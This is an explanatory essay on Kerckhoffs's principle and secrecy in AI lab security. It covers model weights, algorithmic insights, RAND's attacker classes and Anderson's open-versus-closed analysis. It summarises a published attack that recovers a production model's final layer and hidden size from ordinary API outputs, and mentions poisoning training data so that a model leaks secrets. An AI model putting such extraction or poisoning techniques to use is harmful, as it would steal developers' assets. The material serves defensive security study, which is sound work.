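# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Secrecy in AI Lab Defenses

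## What did Kerckhoffs's principle ask for, and what counts as obscurity?

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret that its owner can easily replace after a leak, such as a password or the setting of a cipher machine. The design is the defense's architecture, rules, layout and procedures. Security through obscurity is the opposite approach, which relies mainly on keeping the design secret.

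Kerckhoffs's principle began in nineteenth-century military cryptography and became a maxim of computer security. It now bears on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They hold files and research that criminals, rival firms and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal, and they must decide how much to disclose to the public about their defenses. The principle is easy to cite and overstate in that debate. Gantmann and Akhawe admit in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint of the original article, that they had cited the maxim in their own talks without reading its source.

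### The article of 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German at a business school in Paris. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, adds that he keenly supported the constructed language Volapük. He published his study of ciphers in two parts in the *Journal des sciences militaires*, in January and February 1883. Guillot's *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* gives its total length as about sixty pages.

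The problem that Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set himself was one of numbers. With rare exceptions, only commanders-in-chief in the French army used ciphers. General Lewal, a former head of the army's staff college, wanted every general, regimental chief and commander of a column or post to have one. Kerckhoffs agreed, and asked what sort of cipher could work in so many hands. A few people who exchange letters for a short while, he observed, can get by with any number of ingenious tricks. An army needs a method that will serve its commanders indefinitely. Those commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they should carry no object or paper that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch. For this case he listed six requirements:

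1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they wish.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
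6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Later writers call requirement 2 Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's material part, such as its tables, codebooks or mechanical devices, and not of the key. He wrote that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, any battle in which one of them takes part could compromise it, even if no clerk takes a bribe. He thought this alone was enough to condemn the codebook the French army was then using.

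A few pages later he applied the test to a device that an Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had recently improved. It was a plate with holes. The writer fills in letters through the holes, rotates the plate a quarter turn and repeats until the square is full. The improved method seemed unbreakable to Kerckhoffs, but he rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy. An enemy who took the plate from one captured officer could read the messages of everyone who used an identical plate.

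Losing everything else is tolerable because the key can be changed, as requirement 3 demands, and Gantmann and Akhawe think people who cite the principle often forget that requirement. Kerckhoffs did not think a changeable key solved every problem. Some authorities of his day argued that a breakable cipher would do, since orders in the field lose their value within three or four hours and the army could change keys at will. He replied that once the enemy had broken one dispatch, they could instantly read every later one in the same key, and that nobody should count on changing keys promptly amid the accidents of a long campaign.

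### From ciphers to computer systems

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave the idea its mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key. The sender picks key $i$ and turns the message $M$ into the cryptogram

$$E = T_i M.$$

Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase that became known as Shannon's maxim. Under his definition, the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and the probability that the sender chooses each key, but not which key $i$ the sender chose. All the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have used. A system with a single transformation has no secrecy, however strange it looks, because anyone who knows the system can reverse it.

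Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. One of his two answers was that the definition already covers much of this ignorance. If the enemy cannot tell whether a message uses substitution, transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches alphabets from letter to letter), the choice among the three counts as part of the key. That choice adds at most $\log_2 3$ bits of uncertainty, or about 1.6, compared with about 88 bits for a random substitution alphabet, which has 26! possible keys.

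That reasoning works only if the enemy can list the candidate designs, and a wholly new design would not be on the list. Shannon's other answer covers this case. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since designers must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually. The later history of secret ciphers largely supports him.

Kerckhoffs conceded that no cipher meeting his conditions could be mathematically unbreakable, and promised only a practically unbreakable one. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy is possible even against an enemy who knows the system, provided there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. No officer could memorize such a key. Kerckhoffs's requirements therefore do rule out perfect secrecy, but only because the key must be short enough to memorize, not because the enemy may know the design.

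Computer scientists took the idea beyond ciphers. Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from his work on Multics, an early system that let many users share one computer. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he and Michael Schroeder expanded his article on them the following year into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which includes the principle of "open design". A set of lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, states it as "The design should not be secret." Read literally, this rules out keeping the design secret, whereas Kerckhoffs asked only that it not need to be secret.

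### Three claims under one name

Arguments about obscurity tend to run together three claims:

- A design should survive exposure. Its owner should be able to lose the plans and still be safe.
- The owner should publish the design, because openness makes it better or lets others check it.
- Secrecy adds nothing, so that hiding even a sound design is a waste of effort.

Each can be true while the others are false. A bank might build a vault that would hold against a burglar with the blueprints and still lock up the blueprints, which follows the rule about surviving exposure but ignores the advice to publish. A firm that posts a weak design on its website has taken that advice and broken the rule. Someone who shows that hiding a design delayed an attacker by a month has refuted only the claim that secrecy adds nothing, because the delay doesn't show whether the design held afterward.

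Requirement 2 is only that a system must remain secure if the enemy gets hold of it. The argument for it is that equipment can be captured and that many people must hold it. Under Petitcolas's definition, too, designers should *consider* everything except the key to be public, which they can do without publishing anything. Shannon likewise made an assumption about what the enemy knows and gave no advice about what to publish. His paper began as a confidential report, dated 1946, which the authorities later declassified.

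One passage of the 1883 article complicates this reading. Kerckhoffs told the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone they pleased and neighbouring countries could copy. As policy for one army, that comes close to publication. He expected officers who had studied how to break ciphers to stop making the blunders that give away the key of even the best one, whereas the modern argument relies on outsiders to find flaws in a cipher and report them. He did defend publishing the faults of existing ciphers, because foreign enemies might otherwise exploit them.

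Kerckhoffs favoured openness, but he did not include it in the requirement named after him, and his case for that requirement does not assume that secrecy adds nothing. He called the *need* for secrecy the main defect of existing systems. Anyone arguing that an AI lab should publish its defenses needs other reasons.

### Added secrecy

The fullest recent attempt to supply such reasons comes from computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a consensus, which the field reached only after long argument, that openness usually protects systems better than secrecy does. The paper calls this approach "security by transparency". It covers transparency in AI generally, including what companies disclose about training data and model behaviour, so applying its argument to the theft of AI models extends it.

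They first concede that hiding a system technically does help protect it. If a company builds the best available protections into a system and then declines to explain how it works, attackers may well find it harder to discover a weakness, since they first have to work out what they are attacking. Disclosure would make no difference if the system were perfect, but nobody knows how to build a perfect system.

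Hall and colleagues nonetheless give two reasons why obscurity has a bad name. The first is that people who rely on it take a risk and often acquire a false sense of security. The second is that opacity has side effects that weaken systems over time, whereas open systems attract outsiders who find and report faults. The first reason is an objection to relying on obscurity, which was also Kerckhoffs's point. The second is the real case for publication, and it is an empirical claim about how people behave. The evidence for it is thinner than the field's confidence suggests, since Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of the tradition survives as folklore and institutional memory, with relatively few written records. Park and Park (2026) have since offered a game-theoretic argument for this claim in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

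Hall and colleagues also say that transparency does not require disclosing every detail. They present it as a way of reasoning about what to disclose, to whom, and with what consequences. Under this view, practitioners can keep a design secret, as many do, on top of defenses that would hold without that secrecy. Such added secrecy is fully compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle.

A specialist quoted in the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* explains why designers might assume an enemy has their device and still try to keep it secret. A former official of the computer security center at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, told the specialist that staff there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. If a device was designed for that case, the specialist saw nothing wrong with also trying to keep it secret as "another hurdle".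 Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, is an example. British codebreakers were held up for a time because they did not know the fixed wiring between the keyboard and the rotors. That wiring was part of the design, since operators could not reset it as they reset a key. Its secrecy made the codebreakers' work harder, but could never have been enough to protect German messages by itself.

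Some practitioners go further. A 2004 post on the blog Financial Cryptography denied that the secrecy requirement deserves to be the most famous of the six, and asserted that plenty of systems do deliver security through obscurity. The post names none, but obscurity can help against attackers who scan the whole internet for one flawed program, because they tend to look where that program normally sits. A server that keeps it somewhere unusual may escape the first wave, which gives its owner time to install the fix. Obscurity offers little protection against an attacker who wants that particular server, because they will search it thoroughly and find the program anyway.

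### What AI labs are protecting, and from whom

The most valuable thing in an AI lab is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want them. The weights embody the computing power, data and research that went into training, which by the estimates the report cites cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, because running the stolen model takes only modest computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A successor study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that a stolen weight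 file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of those below it. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers opportunistic professional hackers. OC3 is a broad class that includes criminal groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking organisations, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a lab reaches SL3 when it can protect its weights against OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relabel these levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems.

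The scale is based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and summarized their views on 38 ways of stealing weights as rough scores. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest classes. Several with national security experience said that most attacks by highly resourced states never become public.

Added secrecy might help against an OC2 hacker looking for easy targets, who may turn away from a lab whose layout is unfamiliar. An OC5 operation, as RAND describes it, has dedicated teams that can tailor their research to one organisation, and it can also bribe or plant an employee. A lab that plans for such an attacker should expect its design to leak, much as Kerckhoffs expected an army to lose its codebooks.

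## What is the key, and what is the design, in an AI lab?

Planning for a leaked design helps a lab only if it knows which of its secrets belong to the design. The best known of those secrets, the model weights, are what the defenses protect, as a general's dispatches are what a cipher protects. Keeping the weights secret is therefore consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, even though so much depends on nobody outside copying one file.

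In Shannon's formula for encryption, $E = T_i M$, a lab's weights are the message $M$. The lab can encrypt them using a published standard as the transformation $T$ and a random 32-byte number as the key $i$. The weights are the asset being protected, so keeping them secret is the purpose of the defense, however open its design is.

Encryption also means the lab has to keep only a short key secret instead of terabytes of weights, because a thief who takes the encrypted file without the key has nothing useful. RAND expects labs to encrypt their weights from SL2 upward and to keep every key in a key management system, a dedicated service that stores keys and controls their use. But a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the lab needs other defenses around that machine.

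### Four questions about a secret

Keys, designs and assets differ most clearly in what happens after a leak. Someone who obtains a key can use it until the owner changes it, but someone who obtains the design of a sound defense still can't get in. If an asset leaks, the loss that the defense was meant to prevent has already happened.

Four questions help to sort a lab's secrets:

1. How large is it? A thief can memorize or photograph a short secret, but has to move a large one over a network or on a disk.
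2. How many people must know it? Any of them might make a mistake, take a bribe or change jobs.
3. Can the lab replace it after a leak?
4. Can an outsider discover it by probing, without breaking in?

Three of these overlap with size, access and observability, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe algorithmic insights. The question about replacement comes from Kerckhoffs's third requirement. The nearest property on the RAND list is "shelf life", which is how long an insight stays valuable before something better overtakes it or someone else finds it independently.

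| Secret | Kind | Size | Who must know it | Replaceable? | Discoverable by probing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Key | Up to a few thousand bytes | Nobody, if a secure device holds it | Yes, within days | No, if the lab generated it properly |
| Weight file | Asset | Terabytes | Almost nobody in full | No | In small part |
| Network map | Design | A few documents | Infrastructure and security staff | Slowly, by rebuilding | Partly, by scanning |
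| Training recipe | Asset | A few sentences to thousands of lines of code | The researchers and engineers who use it | No | Sometimes, from the model's behaviour |

Many more people can know a secret than need to know it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important algorithmic secrets. He guessed that only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. He was arguing for a security crackdown and gave no count to support either figure, but a lab can close the gap he described without inventing anything.

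### Why weights are easier to guard than architecture

RAND's 2024 report focused on weights partly because RAND judged them easier to protect than a model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training begins. Frontier weights reach terabytes, and one terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to send out at a steady megabyte per second, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or blocking the copy. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

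More people need to know the architecture, too, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster. Many staff use the weights, but few need to read the whole file freely. A lab can therefore put the weights behind a copy-resistant interface, software that lets staff work with a model while making it hard to copy them out. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires authorized users to go through such an interface.

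RAND gives these reasons in the chapter that explains its choice of subject, and they are reasoning rather than a finding. The experts it consulted scored ways of stealing weights but not ways of stealing an architecture. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

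RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. For each class of attacker, it scored each vector from 1 to 5 by estimating how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. It rated eight vectors infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was highly uncertain.

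Two of those AI-specific vectors don't require a break-in. In distillation, an outsider trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. In extraction, the outsider uses the answers to work out some of the original's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models through ordinary paid access in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

Their attack exploits the last step of a language model. The model turns an internal vector $g$ of $h$ numbers into a score for each of the $l$ words or word fragments it could produce next, by multiplying it by a matrix $W$:

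$$z = W g, \qquad l \gg h.$$

Each list of scores $z$ is long, but all the lists lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can stack them into a table and find its independent directions with a standard method called singular value decomposition. The number of directions is $h$, and the directions give $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found $h$ to be 1024 and 2048. They also found the exact $h$ of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), argues that if the layer below the matrix has a narrow bottleneck, the shape of the collected scores can reveal the bottleneck's width. Simply counting directions overstates that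 width.

Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, which is far from stealing the whole weight file. But they also learned the hidden dimension $h$, which is part of the architecture, and for the two smaller models this cost under 20 dollars. On this evidence, a model's design leaks through its public interface more easily than most of its weights do.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

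The 2026 RAND study covers the secrets that the earlier report left out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, from new architectures and ways of cleaning data to cheap techniques that improve a finished model or make it run faster. They note that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

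Unlike a stolen weight file, a stolen insight can improve every model the thief later builds, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these could still sell the insight to someone who has them.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. It carries 38 over from the work on weights and adds six: elicitation in conversation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Most of the six would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes, but they work on insights because a diagram on a whiteboard or a few lines of code on a laptop screen may be all a rival needs.

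Elicitation is the intelligence technique of steering a friendly conversation until the other person reveals sensitive information. It requires no hacking or bribery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that AI researchers are good targets because their field values open discussion and because they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Workshop participants said that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The example is hypothetical, since the mechanism's inventors published it.

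There is some data on how easily people can see sensitive information on screens. The study cites a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which hired testers tried to see sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered all kinds of sensitive information, and a password is easier to use after a brief look than an equation is.

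The study's evidence is again expert judgment, from 20 participants in a May 2025 workshop. The study lists only one of them as an expert in AI research, compared with three in human intelligence and eight in security engineering or leadership. The group was therefore well suited to judge how spies work, but less suited to judge how much of a training method an outsider could rebuild from an overheard remark.

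Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Some insights are bulky, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, but a lab can't count on its best ideas being bulky. It also can't keep them all in one place, as it can with weights, because the same recipe may exist as code, as a document and in several people's heads.

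The study's main answer is to divide up the knowledge. It sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the five classes of attacker and build on the corresponding levels for weights. It follows an invented request through these levels, from Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mix.

With no internal divisions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and an employee on another team saves it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company has ordinary good security, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2 the team that owns it sends her a summary instead, out of habit and good sense. ISL3 makes the division formal, with codenamed compartments, separate confidentiality agreements and a log of whatever passes between compartments. At ISL4 each compartment has its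 own encryption keys, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people together hand her the summary on a storage device.

The experts agreed that insights should be compartmentalized, but not on how far to take the more expensive measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Miles Brundage argues more generally in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that sharply tightens security on its own will slow both its research and its products. Aschenbrenner makes a more hopeful comparison with quantitative trading firms. People there told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's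 whole advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This evidence is hearsay, but it suggests that even small secrets can be protected.

### When the secret is itself a design

An algorithmic insight, such as a new architecture, is often a design in the everyday sense, and the lab that invented it wants to keep it from competitors. Keeping it secret isn't security through obscurity, because the design describes the product and not the defense around it. The test is whether leaking a design would put the lab's other secrets in more danger. A leaked training recipe leaves the weights and the next recipe about as safe as they were. If a leaked network map puts the weights at risk, the lab was relying on obscurity.

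People who write about AI security don't always distinguish secrets that are valuable assets from secrets that serve as defenses. 0din's *Layers Disclosure*, an entry in the scope of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, lists a network's layer structure as a "valuable trade secret" and also warns that disclosure weakens security "by removing the obscurity of design". A lab can reasonably hide the structure as a trade secret, but as a barrier against attacks on the model it is weak obscurity, given what Carlini and colleagues learned for $20. Dark Reading's *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* calls obscurity meaningless for defending AI systems. Adversarial transferability means that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others, so an attacker can practise on a different model. That is a reason not to rely on a hidden architecture to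 stop manipulation, but it has no bearing on whether a competitor would profit from seeing it.

The harder case is an insight about the defense itself. Suppose a lab invents a better way to detect an employee who is copying weights and doesn't want competitors to have it. The method is then both part of the design and an asset. Kerckhoffs's principle requires it to work even against an employee who knows all about it, but the lab can still keep it private. Unfortunately, a lab with a bad detection method could give the same commercial reason for its silence, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

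Kerckhoffs's remedy doesn't work for algorithmic insights. He could tell an army to replace a codebook that too many officers held with a method that used a changeable key. A lab can encrypt the documents that describe a recipe, but its researchers have to understand the recipe to use it, and the lab can't change what they know the way it would change a password. It can only limit how many people learn the recipe and watch for leaks.

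### Four leaks in one night

Suppose that a lab's signing key, network map, weight file and training recipe all appear online tonight, with the weights unencrypted.

The signing key is the most urgent, because the lab can still do something about it. The lab uses this secret number to mark software or login tokens as genuine, and other machines check the mark with a matching public number. Until those machines stop trusting the old key, anyone who has it can pass off malicious software as the lab's own. RAND describes the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, in which intruders forged login tokens with a stolen key and reached the accounts of dozens of organisations. By next week the lab can issue a new key, order its machines to reject the old one and sign its software again. It also has to look for anything intruders have already done, since a new key won't remove a program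 they have installed. The lab is lucky to know about the leak. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, which is a good reason to change keys on a schedule.

The network map makes the key more dangerous tonight, because an attacker can see which machines to try it on. The map matters less once the lab has replaced the key and any passwords that leaked with it. Staff should read the map as an intruder would and spend the week fixing the weaknesses it reveals, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded research server. Rearranging the whole network would take months. A lab with a sound defense doesn't need to, because RAND already advises labs from SL3 upward to assume that attackers may have studied the system for longer than its developers. The lab has still lost the added secrecy that would have made the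 next intruder spend time exploring. RAND sees some value in that secrecy too, and its SL4 benchmark has labs designate sensitive details of their weight security.

Once a model's weights leak, the lab can't get them back. It can have the file taken down from one site, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded or switch off a copy running on someone else's machines. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The lab should then focus on protecting its next model.

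A leaked training recipe can't be taken back either, though the harm depends on who reads it. A hobbyist can do little with it, while a well-funded competitor might use it in its next training run. If the recipe halves the computing power needed to train a given model, and the field keeps improving training efficiency at its 2012 to 2023 pace, the lab has lost a lead of roughly eight months. Losing the weights would have given away some of that lead anyway, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The lab can compartmentalize its unpublished work more tightly within a week, but competitors will already have read the earlier work.

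## In theory, does hiding a design help the defender or the attacker?

A lab whose network map leaks loses whatever protection the secrecy gave it, and may already have gone years without hearing about flaws that others would have spotted. Hiding a design slows down intruders, but it also slows down anyone who would have found a flaw and reported it. Security specialists have mostly argued from experience about which effect is larger. A few have built models, which reach different answers because they make different assumptions about who can look at a system and how often.

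### Many eyes

The best-known slogan for openness is the programmer Eric Raymond's "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He was writing about open-source software, whose source code anyone may read. If thousands of people read a program, someone should notice each mistake. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too.

*Increased security through open source* (2008) firmly supports Raymond's view. It distinguishes a system's exposure, which is the likelihood of a successful attack, from its risk, which also includes the damage the attack would do. Stolen weights do the same damage whether or not the lab had published its defenses, so the choice between hiding and publishing affects a lab's risk mainly through its exposure.

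Raymond's argument works only if people actually examine the code. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who has warned that open source helps only if people study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. Another critic they cite worries that many people who benefit from open software have little incentive to work on it. *open source security*, a survey of the debate, quotes two more sceptics. John Viega thinks that open code can be more secure, but that knowing so many people could check it gives users a false sense of security. Hall and colleagues make the same criticism of obscurity. Fred Schneider doubts that the many readers would spot the bugs that matter, and claims that "bugs in the code are not the dominant means of attack".

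Schneider's point matters for AI labs because code review can't stop an employee from taking a bribe. Public review could still help if a lab published its procedures and people read them, because a reader might notice that one bribed employee would be enough to defeat the lab's defenses.

### Why openness might make no difference

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought both camps were approaching the question the wrong way. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he used a result from software reliability engineering to argue that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

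The engineers had a rule of thumb. If a large system has to run for 100,000 hours between failures, its makers must test it for at least 100,000 hours. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and each later one takes longer. To make this precise, suppose that flaw $i$ turns up at an average rate of $\varepsilon_i$ per hour of testing. The chance that it survives $T$ hours is $e^{-\varepsilon_i T}$. The rate at which the next hour of testing turns up some flaw is therefore

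$$E(T) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, e^{-\varepsilon_i T}.$$

If every flaw were equally hard to find, this rate would fall exponentially and the testers would soon run out of flaws. Real systems have a few flaws that show up within minutes and a great many that take years. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later chapter that sketches the proof, shows that in a well-tested system the density of flaws with a rate near $\varepsilon$ is about $K/\varepsilon$. The sum then becomes

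$$E(T) \approx \int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon T}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{K}{T}.$$

The constant $K$ reflects how good the system was before testing, and a lower value is better. Doubling the testing only halves the rate at which flaws turn up. This fits Eric Rescorla's analysis of security flaw databases, which found that years of discoveries barely reduced the number of flaws left to find.

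Now suppose that the owner hides the design, and that people without it need $\lambda$ times as long to find any given flaw. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software. After $t$ hours of testing, these outsiders have done only as much good as $t/\lambda$ hours with the plans in hand, so more flaws remain. An attacker who had the plans would find them at the rate $K/(t/\lambda)$. But the attacker doesn't have the plans either, and also works $\lambda$ times more slowly:

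$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}.$$

That is the rate for an open system after $t$ hours of testing. The hidden system has more flaws left, but each is harder to find, and the two effects cancel.

When some readers took this to mean that openness never matters, Anderson replied with a comparison to auctions. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions any well-behaved auction raises the same revenue, yet when European governments auctioned mobile-phone spectrum, small differences in the rules led to large differences in revenue. Such a theorem is useful because it shows which departures from the ideal to look for. Anderson's result assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it, and that secrecy slows testers as much as it slows attackers.

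### What a leak does to the sum

That last assumption fails for a lab's own staff, because they have access to the design. In a hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from Anderson, a lab builds a system to guard its weights, and employees with full access test it for 1,000 hours. Outsiders then test it for another 9,000 hours. If the lab keeps the design secret, the outsiders work ten times more slowly, so their 9,000 hours accomplish as much as 900 hours with the design.

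| | Effective hours of testing | Attacker's speed | Rate at which the attacker finds flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 | Full | $K/10{,}000$ |
| Closed, still secret | 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 | One tenth | $K/19{,}000$ |
| Closed, then leaked | 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 | Full | $K/1{,}900$ |

If $K$ is 10, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours on average to find a way into the open system, 1,900 hours for the secret system, and 190 hours for the leaked one. A team of five working forty-hour weeks would need five weeks for the open system, nine and a half for the secret one, and less than one for the leaked one. Secrecy nearly doubles the attacker's work while it lasts, but after a leak the attacker needs less than a fifth of the time they would have needed if the lab had published the design at the start.

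Which choice is better depends on how likely the attacker is to have the plans. If that probability is $p$, the two choices are equally good on average when

$$(1-p)\,\frac{K}{19{,}000} + p\,\frac{K}{1{,}900} = \frac{K}{10{,}000},$$

which gives $p = 0.1$. The size of the slowdown turns out not to matter. For $a$ hours of testing with full access and $b$ hours by outsiders, the break-even probability is always

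$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

the share of the testing done by people who had the plans. With a threefold slowdown instead of a tenfold one, the answer is still one in ten.

A lab that worries about amateurs might put the chance of a leak below the threshold $p^*$. A lab that worries about an OC5 state operation would be rash to do the same, because such an operation can bribe or plant an employee. But if employees do almost all of the testing, $p^*$ is close to one, and hiding the design is the better choice even if it will probably leak.

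This assumes that outsiders put in 9,000 hours either way, which favors secrecy. If they don't test a closed system at all, the lab has only its 1,000 in-house hours. The attacker's rate is then $K/10{,}000$ while the design stays secret, the same as for the open system, and $K/1{,}000$ after a leak. Secrecy then gives the lab no advantage even before a leak. So the case for publishing depends heavily on whether publication brings in testers who would otherwise stay away.

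### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Anderson listed more than a dozen ways in which real systems depart from his ideal. Several matter for an AI lab, and hiding a design helps the defender in some of these cases and the attacker in others.

Developers often don't fix a flaw when they hear about it. A study Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame. Outside reports do little for a lab that behaves like this. But a lab that wants to fix its own network can do so at once, while a software vendor has to persuade millions of customers to install the repair.

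In-house testing may be less effective than its hours suggest. Anderson observed that evaluators on a vendor's payroll are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product once it is on sale. Testers also notice different things, so a second tester may quickly find several bugs in a program that the first had come to consider reliable. If 1,000 hours of in-house testing are equivalent to only 300, the break-even probability falls and the case for publishing is stronger.

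Attackers also have an advantage that openness does little to remove. Anderson compared them to bandits in the Wild West, who can mass their forces against any one bank while the sheriff has to guard them all. He gives the extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one flaw, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. A lab in this position gains little from extra testers of any kind and would do better to build a simpler system.

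Volunteers might close some of that gap if there were enough of them. Anderson was doubtful, because testing is boring and people mostly fix the faults that annoy them. He thought volunteers were unlikely to study an obscure part of Linux, such as its smartcard drivers, as closely as an enemy government might. He also gave the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's counter-argument that a large enough community will contain somebody willing to do almost any job for almost nothing. The software that guards a frontier model would probably interest more volunteers than a smartcard driver does.

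The flaws in a system may also be related, so that finding one leads to the next. For about twenty years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Like the leaked system in the example, the processors had undergone very little hostile testing before the attacks began.

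These theoretical arguments are hard to check against real data. In the early 2000s Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users, so if users count as testers, it should have been ten to twenty times more reliable. Anderson guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code and more effective testing. That would favor openness, but two operating systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question. Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version. In 2026 Park and Park still knew of no rigorous empirical study of obscurity. They said this was partly because it is hard to find out what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it.

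### Traps that work once

Anderson counts every hour of an attacker's work equally. But an intruder who sets off an alarm in the first hour may not get a second hour, and Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, built his model around this difference. His 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, describes a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. A trespasser on the path at night may well fall in. One who survives will step around it next time and may tell friends, who may tell everyone else.

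Swire thinks secrecy works well against first attacks and badly against later ones. He judges how closely an attack resembles a first attack by whether attackers strike once or repeatedly, how much they learn each time, and how easily they share what they learn.

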